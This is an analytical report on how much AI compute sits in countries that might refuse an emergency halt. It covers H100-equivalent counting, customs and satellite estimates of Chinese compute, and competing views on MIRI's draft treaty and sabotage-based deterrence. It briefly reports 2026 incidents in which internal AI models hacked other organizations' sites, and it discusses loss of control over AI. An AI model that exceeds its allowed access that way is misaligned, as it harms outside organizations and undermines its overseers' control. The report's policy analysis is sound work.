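# AI compute in countries unlikely to join an emergency halt

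## What a halt would have to reach and how AI compute is counted

Companies train and run AI models on specialized chips, installed by the thousand in data centers. During training, a model learns from data, often over weeks or months; inference is the use of the finished model to answer users. AI compute is the computing capacity of the chips built for these two jobs. An emergency halt is an order by one or more governments to stop training or running specified AI systems at short notice, for instance because one of them has turned out to be dangerous. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, but some is in countries whose governments might refuse to take part. Whether a halt could work depends partly on how much compute those countries have and whether anyone could stop it from outside.

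### What a halt asks of a government

A government that orders a halt has to find the data centers, tell their operators to stop, and cut power or network connections where an operator refuses.

Large data centers are probably the easiest sites to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have governments move nearly all AI chips into declared facilities in advance, where inspectors can monitor them. According to its notes, locating large data centers should pose few problems because intelligence agencies are likely to know where they are. The research group Epoch AI also lists many of them in a public database built from satellite images and permits, which it describes in *AI data centers*. Smaller sites are harder to find, and the draft leaves most of that work to each country's own authorities. In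 an emergency, governments would not have time to move chips into declared facilities, so they would start from whatever lists they already had.

At least in the American case, the order to stop would go to a few companies. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It is less obvious what the order should cover. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five best-equipped developers of advanced models probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at that date. Much of the rest ranks social media posts, generates video, or runs smaller and older models. A government can shut down these other uses along with its target, or it can try to stop only certain systems. The second option requires knowing which jobs are running on which chips, which the operator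 and its customer may know but outsiders mostly don't.

Cutting a data center's network connection stops it from serving users, but a training run that fits inside one site can continue. Cutting its power stops both once any backup generators run out of fuel. The notes to the draft treaty suggest that states could shut down a violator's data centers without much collateral damage. That may be true of the buildings, but the notes don't mention the hospitals, banks and other customers that might depend on the same cloud company.

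### Why plans for a halt center on chips

A halt could control chips more easily than researchers, published methods or models, because people move, methods spread, and anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them. Chips can't be copied this way. Each costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and few companies can supply them. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei designed the chips that provide the large majority of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the advanced silicon and packaging for the leading designers.

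Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. In September 2024 the largest known AI data center, Colossus 1 in Memphis, had the computing power of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest known site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. Power use also reveals such sites. OpenAI's rented data centers had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) compares to the demand of roughly 1.5 million American homes.

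This reasoning is weaker for an operator who wants to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that detecting rogue data centers looks difficult, and recommends tracking the chips themselves instead. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and cooling and other equipment roughly double that, so 10,000 of them need about 14 megawatts, which is no more than a factory can draw. Tracking chips avoids this problem only if someone has recorded where they went since the day of sale, and smuggling breaks that record.

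### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ greatly in speed, so a simple count is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts instead convert chips into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A chip's H100e value is the peak number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second, divided by the same figure for one H100. An 8-bit operation is arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits, a format developers now commonly use for both training and inference. Google's TPUv7 is equal to about 2.3 H100e.

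No 8-bit speed had been published for Huawei's Ascend 910C, the main Chinese AI chip of 2025, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) assumes twice the chip's 16-bit speed, or 1,500 to 1,600 trillion operations per second. An H100 performs roughly 2,000 trillion, so one 910C counts as about 0.77 H100e, and a data center with 100,000 of them has a capacity of 77,000 H100e.

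H100e measures only arithmetic. A chip also has to fetch data from memory, and in inference this is often the slower part, because the chip rereads the model's parameters for each new piece of text while its arithmetic units wait. In training, arithmetic is usually the limit, which is why Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate there. Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market under US export controls, counts for only 0.15 H100e in Epoch AI's sales table, yet its memory is faster than the H100's. A stock of H20s would therefore look negligible when counted in H100e but still serve many users.

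The measure also leaves out networking. A large training run spreads over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links between them keep the chips from working at full speed. To correct for both gaps, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposed an index that adds memory and chip-to-chip communication to raw speed. Estimates of growth depend considerably on the measure used. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold, while its 8-bit compute had grown only 2.6-fold. H100e may be the wrong measure for a halt that bans running a system rather than training a new one.

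Chips also run below their rated peak speed in practice. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a model of inference to 111 test runs on Nvidia chips and estimated that they reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. These estimates don't cover Huawei's chips, whose performance would depend partly on software. If Chinese software achieves a smaller share of peak speed than Nvidia's does, H100e figures overstate China's compute.

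### The world total and its growth

Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold a total of about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Fewer were running, because buyers need time to install them. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were in operation at that date. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were.

These totals are rough estimates. Epoch AI derives them from company revenues, chip prices and analysts' reports, and the top of most of its 90% intervals is about twice the bottom. It doesn't explicitly subtract retired chips. It tracks five designers, and Huawei is the only Chinese one, so the totals omit smaller Chinese makers. Epoch AI also revises its estimates, and in March 2026 it cut its figure for Amazon's Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million. At about 0.67 H100e per chip, that correction removed some 740,000 H100e, which is more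 than Huawei's entire 2025 output, estimated by You et al. at 530,000 H100e.

Growth matters more than most of these errors, since the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew at a rate of about sixfold per year. Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI doesn't find this slowdown statistically significant and thinks it may reflect a lull between two generations of chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that shipments of Google's chips alone came to 2 million H100e in one quarter of 2026, a tenth of everything the world had bought by the end of 2025.

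These numbers give a rough total of somewhat above 50 million H100e sold by late 2026. If the stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, about 13 million of that was new, and two and a half times as much in 2026 would add about 33 million. Li's 2.6-fold growth gives nearly the same total. This is an extrapolation and nobody has counted the chips, but it suggests that a year-old estimate of any country's compute could easily be less than half of what is there now.

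### Location, ownership, use and control

Statements such as "China has a tenth of the world's compute" may refer to where the chips are, who owns them, who uses them, or who could switch them off. These meanings are easy to confuse, especially when the figures are similar. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. Five American companies own 71%, but some of their chips are abroad.

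Compute can also be counted by who uses it, which may not be who owns it. OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the largest users of compute in the world, but they own very little of it and rent from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* discusses whether to count only the compute that a developer procures and controls directly, since cloud companies also run the developers' models on their own machines. Colossus 1 is in Tennessee and belongs to SpaceX, and Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of it. The difference between owner and user hardly matters for a halt here, because the site, its owner and its tenant are all under the authority of one government.

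Compute can be counted by location, owner or user, and the choice matters a great deal when these are in different countries. Suppose a Chinese firm rents 10,000 Nvidia H100s in a Malaysian data center from an American cloud company. Epoch AI noted in its estimate of chip smuggling into China that the US export controls then in force generally permitted such rentals, subject to restrictions on end use and checks against sanctions lists. A map of chips by country would show 10,000 H100e in Malaysia, but the compute is American by ownership and Chinese by use. The resulting models would belong to the Chinese firm, although the chips never entered China and would not appear in estimates of smuggling.

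Several parties could switch these chips off. The cloud company can close the customer's account from an office in the United States, probably within minutes, and the US government can order it to. Malaysia's government can send officials to the building or have the electricity cut. The Chinese government can tell the Chinese firm to stop, but it has no direct way to keep the machines running if the cloud company closes the account. Nvidia might also have some technical means of its own, though this is disputed. So if the United States ordered a halt and Malaysia ignored it, the chips could still be switched off.

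Who could shut down the chips depends on who owns them and where they are. If a Malaysian company owned the same 10,000 chips, the US government would have no account to close and would have to persuade either the company or its government. It could threaten to withhold future chips, but withholding them would not stop the installed ones from running. If the chips were in China and a Chinese firm owned them, only the firm and the Chinese government could directly shut them down.

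Compute outside the coalition is AI compute located in countries whose governments do not enforce the halt. Counting by location is a sensible starting point, since police and power companies work within borders. But this count is an upper limit on what would keep running, because some of the chips have American owners who would obey an American order.

### Which states might refuse

Which countries would be likely to refuse a halt is a judgement, and it depends on the circumstances. A government that had just seen an AI system do serious damage at home would behave differently from one that had only heard about the danger from the United States. If the United States led a halt based on evidence that others couldn't fully check, China and Russia would be the most likely to refuse. Both are its rivals and could suspect that the order was meant to preserve an American lead. China matters far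 more here than Russia because it has about a tenth of the compute sold since 2022.

The Gulf states, chiefly the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, are American partners with their own aims. Their governments have made AI a national project that depends on American chips. If they refused to join a halt, they could lose the next shipment, but joining would idle an investment they made partly to depend less on others. They seem more likely than China to join, perhaps after bargaining over the terms.

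Malaysia, Indonesia and India are non-aligned, and none has a defense treaty that would oblige it to follow Washington. Their data centers serve both domestic and foreign firms. These countries seem more likely to delay than to refuse openly. A ministry might ask for the evidence, look for a law that allows it to close a private business, or wait to see what its neighbors do. If the order is to stop within days, a two-month delay would have the same practical effect as a refusal.

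## Three views on a halt that some countries refuse to join

If China refuses to join a halt, the United States can drop the idea, try to persuade China to join, or stop anyway and put pressure on whoever continues. There is a serious argument for each option. These arguments share more premises than is obvious from their conclusions, and part of the disagreement is about checkable facts, such as how much compute China has.

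### The case that a halt without China defeats itself

At a public event on 8 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out an American pause. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Senator Bernie Sanders had called for an immediate pause on AI development the week before. Bessent also leads the American side in AI talks with China, so he would probably be the one asking Beijing to stop.

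His argument starts from America's narrow lead over China in AI, which he put at three to six months in April, as Curtis reported in *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. People who want a halt don't dispute this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

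The argument also depends on the claim that falling behind would do great, perhaps permanent, harm. Bessent said at the September event that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). In June he had said the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). Senator Jim Banks warned in March that a victorious China would "dominate us" (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Exclusive*, 2026).

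*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes the theory behind such warnings. If only one country had AI better than humans at most cognitive tasks, that country might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way in every field indefinitely. One reason for doubt, according to the paper, is that the country would have to make itself nearly safe from retaliation by nuclear-armed rivals, which is technically very demanding.

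Even someone who doubts that China could dominate the world might accept the argument's claim that a country that stops alone is still in danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies game theory to a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level across all cognitive work. If the winner's AI obeys the winner, the loser ends up with roughly nothing. If the winner loses control of it, both suffer the catastrophe. So a country that stops while its rival continues gives up its chance of winning and is still exposed to the rival's mistakes. Bessent expressed a more everyday version of this worry in October, when he told Axios that Chinese models are perhaps 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones, lack guardrails, and can spread anywhere, as Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*.

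Bessent also sees the lead as a source of bargaining power. In May he said that keeping it was "of utmost importance" and was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails, according to Lawder (2026) in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. On this reasoning, a unilateral halt would give up the leverage needed to negotiate a joint one. President Trump seems to hold a similar view. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Other politicians apply the argument to data center construction. When New York paused the building of AI data centers in July, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the decision "backwards" and Senator John Fetterman warned that "China wins", as Bennett (2026) reported in *New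 York's AI data center pause sparks warnings US could lose ground*.

The main reply, from the Center for American Progress, is that Bessent's refusal assumes China won't engage, which talks could test. The Center argues that the two governments don't need to trust each other, only to see that losing control of AI would hurt them both. An AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and Beijing probably thinks an American company is more likely to release one. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, adds that the strongest pressure on American AI companies seems to come from one another. If so, China is a weaker reason for their speed than they suggest.

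The events of 2026 also fit badly with a flat rule against pausing. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that internal models had hacked other organizations' sites. Both companies paused training on new models and largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. The US government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks. Neither the companies nor the government waited for China to do the same. When Axios asked about executives who fear losing control of their models, Bessent himself said "they should slow down".

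His argument is therefore much stronger against a long, general halt than against a short one aimed at particular systems. If the lead is three to six months, a three-week halt uses up only a fraction of it, while a one-year halt erases it and lets China move ahead.

Advancing the frontier might also be slower than catching up to it. The US government accuses Chinese companies of distillation, training their models on the output of more advanced American ones. If the accusation is right, a halt that switched off the leading American models would prevent Chinese developers from copying them. Those developers would have to advance the frontier themselves, with whatever compute they had.

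### The case for halting together with China

MIRI agrees with Bessent that an American pause on its own would fail, but draws the opposite conclusion. It fears superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and it thinks nobody knows how to control such a system. If so, a race to build one would have no winner, and China would have as much reason to stop as the United States.

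In its draft agreement, published in November 2025, MIRI argues that a pact between the United States and China alone would hold only until the next closest developer caught up, likely within a couple of years, so everyone else would have to stop too. MIRI expects that the two countries could persuade nearly all other states to join, using their political weight, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions. That seems plausible for states that depend on one of the two for chips or security, but MIRI has no close precedent to support this forecast.

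Under the draft agreement, an Executive Council would govern the coalition by consensus, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body would do the daily work and could order a pause in one training run, or in a whole class of runs, if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities or behavior. This is the closest the draft comes to an emergency halt. But each Council member could veto the technical body's decisions, so a pause would last only as long as both the United States and China accepted it.

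The draft measures training in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations that a run performs. Its main limits are as follows.

| Activity | Limit | What happens above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model | 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Any training run | 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run |
| Keeping chips together or networked | 16 H100e | The chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |

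MIRI set the ban slightly below the level of the leading models of August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these are free to download, so no treaty could stop people from using them. The stricter limit on further training is meant to stop people from improving them much.

The chip limit follows from the training limits, since 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. That many cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely break the rule by accident. The limit also counts memory capacity, so chips with slow arithmetic and plenty of memory, such as Nvidia's H20, would reach it at a lower H100e total.

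Fixed limits on computation become less effective as training methods improve. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and better AI chips. MIRI admits that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea.

To find undeclared chips, governments would start with the largest sites. The plan is to monitor every cluster above 10,000 H100e from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. Officials would compare owners' declarations with the sales records of chip designers and server makers, and question the technicians who build and cool data centers. They might also inspect every aluminum smelter, because a smelter draws about as much power as a large data center and could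 hide one.

A government that hides its own project is a harder case. The draft relies on American and Chinese intelligence services, whistleblowers, and short-notice inspections of suspected sites, called challenge inspections. Members would offer whistleblowers protection and asylum, and an inspected country would have to grant access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, could each block inspections on their own territory. In practice, the draft would have to rely on espionage there.

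Countries that stay out would find it hard to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. They could still rent chips in member countries, under monitoring, though members could end that too. If a non-member pursued superintelligence anyway, members would start with sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft permits sabotage and military force only as a last resort. These measures suit a long ban better than an emergency, because AI chips already in use usually last a few years, according to MIRI.

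MIRI acknowledges that the agreement could fail. It wrote that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign one. A member might run a secret program, or a country outside the agreement might go ahead openly, and MIRI doesn't claim to know how well enforcement would work. Leaders who suspected a secret project might abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and sanctions did not stop its weapons program. A new way of building AI that needed few chips would also undermine the agreement.

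One of these admissions has become more serious since MIRI made it. The draft mainly controls training, and MIRI says that once a dangerous model exists, governments would also have to control inference, by more invasive means. In August 2025 it thought that existing models did not obviously do much to help build their successors, but according to the Center for American Progress, a leading AI company has since said that they already do. The trouble in the incidents of July 2026 also came from models that already existed. A halt prompted by something similar would have to stop those models from running, which the draft's training limits would not do.

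Another objection to relying on a joint halt is that it would take time to set up. Members would have 120 days to register their chip clusters, so they would have to sign well before a crisis. MIRI describes a gradual path to the agreement, with secure communication channels between American and Chinese officials as an early step. The incident alert system that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 looks like a start on that step, but an alert doesn't commit either side to stop anything.

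The other objection is that China may see the agreement as a trap. Thorbecke reports that an account affiliated with Chinese state television has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. The draft gives some grounds for this fear, because it would restrict research into better chipmaking, where China is behind, and so might keep it from catching up. In return, sales of AI chips between members would normally go ahead, which China badly wants. Beijing would have to weigh access to the best foreign chips against giving up on making its own, and it isn't obvious which it would choose.

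### The case for stopping first and compelling the rest

A coalition might not need China's consent to a halt if it held enough of the world's AI compute. The United States has most of that compute and China only about a tenth, so if the United States and its allies stopped, most of the world's capacity to build dangerous systems would be idle whatever China did. Any country that continued would have far less compute, no new chips from the coalition and no new American models to learn from. The coalition would keep its own chips and could threaten to restart them if a rival came close. It could then use sanctions or other threats against countries that refused to join.

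Different people defend different parts of this argument. Sanders wants an immediate pause and bases his case on the companies' admissions that they are losing control. Those admissions are a reason to stop, but they don't provide a plan for compelling China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the best-known proposal for compulsion, argues for deterrence by threatened sabotage. It also recommends that states strengthen their economies and militaries with AI, and keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. The strategy accepts continued competition and does not ask a coalition to stop first, so it supports only the last step of the argument.

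Hendrycks and colleagues call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would feel threatened enough to sabotage the project. Sabotage would be relatively easy, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers. Each state knows this, so none should expect such a bid to succeed, and each has a reason not to try. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the situation between the leading AI powers.

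Applied to a halt, the threat would run from the coalition to whoever carried on. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks, though. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains why with a formula for the prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

Here π is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and I can be read as the fixed cost of acting. If D is 100, I is 1 and the strike has an even chance of success, the prize must be worth more than 102 to justify the attack. If the chance is one in twenty, the prize must be worth more than 1,920, so hardly any prize would be enough, and fear of retaliation keeps the peace. But the paper argues that the loser of a race for AGI would have no way to retaliate, because the winner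 would dominate in every field.

Threatening sabotage is meant to solve this problem by letting the coalition act before the race is over. For that to work, the coalition must notice the project in time and be able to do it lasting damage. Both would be easier if the chips were in one enormous data center than if they were spread over dozens of ordinary buildings.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes several other objections. Deterrence works only if the governments involved already believe in it, because a leader who doesn't take the threat seriously will not back down. It is also likely to be temporary, since better chips and algorithms would gradually let states achieve more with fewer chips. And sabotage could escalate, even to nuclear war. The paper finds that a race raises the risk of escalation too, so it doesn't conclude that racing is safer.

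Russia and China both have nuclear weapons, which makes escalation the most serious of these objections. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that rivals might attack the United States, even at the risk of nuclear war, to keep it from getting powerful AI first. A coalition that had visibly stopped would give them less reason to attack, but keeping its chips ready to restart, as a threat, would restore some of that reason.

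Threats of sabotage are also irrelevant to most of the countries that might not join. If the United Arab Emirates or Malaysia took two months to close a rented data center, it would not be bidding for world domination. Attacking a partner's buildings would make no sense when an American cloud company might be able to close the customer's account. For these countries, the case for stopping first depends on contracts, ownership and the supply of chips, which give the coalition much more leverage in some places than in others.

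### Where the three arguments part

The amount of compute outside the coalition matters most to the case for stopping first. If China has a tenth of the world's compute and uses much of it to serve customers, a coalition might be able to stop for months without great danger. If smuggled chips and rented data centers abroad add a lot to that share, Bessent's worry becomes more serious. His argument depends on China having enough compute to pass the American frontier, not just approach it.

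How long a halt could last depends on how fast compute grows in the countries that refuse to join. Bessent and MIRI both expect China to close the gap within months of an American pause, but neither says how quickly it could advance after that. Its pace would depend partly on whether it can replace foreign chips with its own. If it can, refusing to sell it chips would lose most of its effect, whether a coalition had halted alone or China had stayed out of MIRI's agreement.

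The three arguments also rest on different assumptions about who can cut off the remaining compute. MIRI's proposal would place inspectors in every large facility before a crisis. A coalition that stopped first would have no inspectors in China, and elsewhere it would depend on cloud companies, chipmakers and host governments to cut off compute. MIRI expects those governments to follow if Washington and Beijing lead together. They might not follow Washington alone, especially if Beijing offered them chips or investment to stay out.

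The sharpest disagreement is about China. Bessent says it won't pause, MIRI thinks it would if its leaders understood the danger, and the Center for American Progress wants to ask it. If China did join, Bessent's objection would no longer apply, and most of the compute still outside the halt would be in countries that depend on coalition members for chips.

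## How analysts estimate compute that governments do not disclose

The governments most likely to refuse a halt don't publish counts of their AI chips that outsiders can check. Analysts infer the numbers from evidence such as chipmakers' revenue, customs forms and rooftop cooling towers. This evidence is fairly good for Nvidia's total sales but much weaker for Chinese chips in Chinese data centers, which a coalition would have the least power to shut down.

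### Company accounts

Estimates of the world total usually start with chip sellers' revenue. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing products every quarter, and Epoch AI uses it to estimate how many chips were sold. Epoch AI removes the few percent that come from software and cloud services, then splits the rest among chip models using what Nvidia tells investors about the mix. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. For the Hopper generation (the H100 and its successor, the H200), about $126 billion in sales at roughly $30,000 per chip gives 4.2 million chips.

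Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given shipment figures that can be compared with Epoch AI's estimates. He said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips outside China by October 2025. For the next generation, Blackwell, he gave a figure of 3 million, while Epoch AI's model estimates about 2.5 million. An error of 15% is small for estimates of undisclosed compute.

Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei, which makes China's most important AI chips, are less reliable because Epoch AI has no revenue model for the company and instead combines volume estimates from outside analysts. Its current dataset also covers Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer that discloses its unit sales in its annual report.

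Analysts can learn little from revenue figures about where the chips went. Legal sales to China are a partial exception, because Nvidia designed special models for that market to comply with export controls. The A800 and H800 brought in around 20% of its AI computing revenue until the United States banned them in October 2023, and the H20 brought in about 13% from February 2024 to April 2025. But if a reseller buys H100s in Singapore and ships them to Shenzhen, Nvidia's accounts look the same as if the chips had stayed in Singapore. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to the companies that own them, which narrows the search, but it doesn't track who uses them.

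### Customs records

Plants in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, mounting the finished silicon together with its memory. Most chips therefore cross at least one border on the way to a data center, and customs records can show where they went. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a dataset of AI chip imports. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the dataset combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. Customs records alone would miss chips that China makes and uses at home. The basic calculation is to trace shipments to the country where they end up, convert them into computing power, and add what that country makes for itself.

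This dataset is the source of the 72% share for the United States since 2022 and the 10% share for China, which includes Chinese-made chips. The rest of the world has about 18%, which is about nine million H100e if the world total is around 50 million, or nearly twice China's share. Only part of that 18% would be outside the coalition, because it includes close American allies as well as the Gulf states and Malaysia.

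The American share is still rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The same report puts China's share of the world's AI chips at 18% by number. Since China has 10% of compute, its average AI chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Counting chips would therefore make China's share of compute look almost twice as large as it is.

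Customs data are hard to use because trade codes are broad. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data site OEC, uses the international code for processors and controllers as a proxy for AI chips and reports $304 billion of imports under it in 2023. Nvidia's AI computing revenue for nearly the same period was $38.9 billion, so most of those processors must have gone into phones, cars and other machines. American records use finer, ten-digit codes. In *Trade in AI-Related Products*, Waugh (2026) used a language model to pick out the codes that cover equipment for AI infrastructure. Goods under those codes made up 23% of American imports in 2025, but they also include much more than chips.

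Chips may also pass through several countries. Hong Kong and other places that re-export much of what they import are at the top of OEC's raw import tables. Waugh finds that Mexico is important both as a source of American imports and as a destination for exports. An analyst who counted chips only where they were first imported would credit such places with compute that had since been shipped elsewhere.

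The largest doubt about China's 10% is whether it includes smuggled chips, which is unclear from Epoch AI's summary of the dataset. Customs records could reveal some of them. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Whether an analyst places most of those servers in China or Malaysia therefore depends on which country's records they use. Neither country's records would include chips that went undeclared at both borders.

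A rough check suggests that the 10% figure includes smuggled chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that about 660,000 smuggled H100e made up a third of China's compute through 2025. China would then have had about two million H100e in total, a tenth of the 20 million sold worldwide by then. Without the smuggled chips, its share would have been under 7%. But the customs dataset runs into 2026 and both estimates are imprecise, so the match could be a coincidence. If the dataset leaves out smuggled chips, China's true share is probably closer to 13%.

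### Satellite images: the Horinger study

Satellite images show a building regardless of how its chips got there. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses them to measure Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, probably one of the largest AI data centers in China.

Cottier and Bye counted four apparently complete buildings, leaving out the campus's northern zone. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, but the northern zone has far fewer cooling towers than the others. Modern AI servers tend to have more than ten times the industry's average power density, so buildings with so little cooling are unlikely to hold many of them.

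They then identified the type, size and number of cooling units at each building and estimated how much heat the units could remove. Computers turn almost all of their electricity into heat, so this figure also indicates the building's IT power, which is the power it can supply to its computers. The estimate for the four buildings was 286 megawatts. A site's total power, which includes cooling, is typically about 1.3 times its IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

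The images also helped show which buildings were running. In one, water vapor seemed to hang above a cooling tower. In another, the cooling fans had colored ghosts, which appear because the blades move between the moments when a satellite records each color. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in its directory of data centers, uses such signs to conclude that one building was running by June 2025, a second by May 2026 and a third by August 2026. The fourth was complete by September but had shown no sign of running. Epoch AI also assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use, the reported rate for the surrounding district. Removing the idle building and the empty racks reduces the 286 megawatts to 170.

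Cottier and Bye inferred which chips were using that power from estimates of Huawei's sales over time, assuming that a chip enters service four months after its sale. On that basis, the first building holds mostly Ascend 910Cs with some older 910Bs, and the other two hold only 910Cs. The total is about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or one chip for every 1.5 kilowatts of IT power. At about 0.76 H100e per 910C, Horinger has roughly 81,000 H100e. That is about 7% of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world.

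The 90% interval for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, an almost fourfold range. Converting power to chips probably introduces the most error, since satellite images can't show what is in the racks. The estimate uses an occupancy rate for a whole district and a chip mix based on Huawei's overall sales. The campus also appears to serve many kinds of customers, so some of the power may go to ordinary servers.

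If every rack were full, the central estimate would rise only to about 107,000 H100e, so empty racks alone can't explain a range that reaches 141,000. Much of the error must also come from the cooling step or from uncertainty about each chip's power and speed.

Cottier and Bye checked their result against Huawei's total output. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910C chips by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have taken about 11% of them, a share they consider plausible. The check is weaker than it appears because they had already used the same sales estimates to decide which chips were in the buildings.

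In an emergency, signs that a site is operating might be more useful than its chip count. A government that knew a large site's location could check whether it had stopped by looking for vapor and moving fans. But it would need far more images than Epoch AI had. The Horinger timeline uses seven high-resolution images, with a gap of almost nine months between June 2025 and March 2026. An operator could also leave the fans running over idle chips or, in cold weather, perhaps run some chips with few fans. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* seems right to describe imagery as one of several methods for monitoring future AI agreements.

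### Working back from a country's models

Analysts can also ask how many chips a country would need to train and serve the models its companies offer. For training, a common rule of thumb is that each parameter of a model requires about six operations for each token, or fragment of text, that the model learns from. The number of chips is then

$$n = \frac{6ND}{u\,s\,t}$$

where N is the number of parameters active for each token, D is the number of tokens, s is the peak speed of an H100 (about 2×10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second), u is the share of that speed the chips achieve, and t is the length of the run in seconds.

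For example, training a model with 40 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6×10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 took. A 60-day run would need about 700 H100e if the chips reach half of their peak speed, or about 2,100 if they reach a sixth. Analysts also have to guess the length of the run unless the developer discloses it.

Serving users takes about two operations per parameter per token. If the same model produced a trillion tokens a day on chips running at a tenth of their peak speed, it would need about 4,600 H100e. A tenth of peak speed is realistic when the chips spend most of their time waiting for data from memory.

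These calculations give only a minimum. Even 2,100 H100e is about 0.3% of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026, so a country could release an impressive model and leave nearly all of its compute unaccounted for. The method misses failed runs, experiments and models that a company or an army keeps private. It also doesn't show where the chips are, since a Chinese company may have trained its model in Malaysia. Epoch AI's AI Chip Users explorer comes closest to a full account of this kind, with estimates of how much compute the leading developers use for research, training and inference, but it counts by company, not by country.

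### Lists of known clusters

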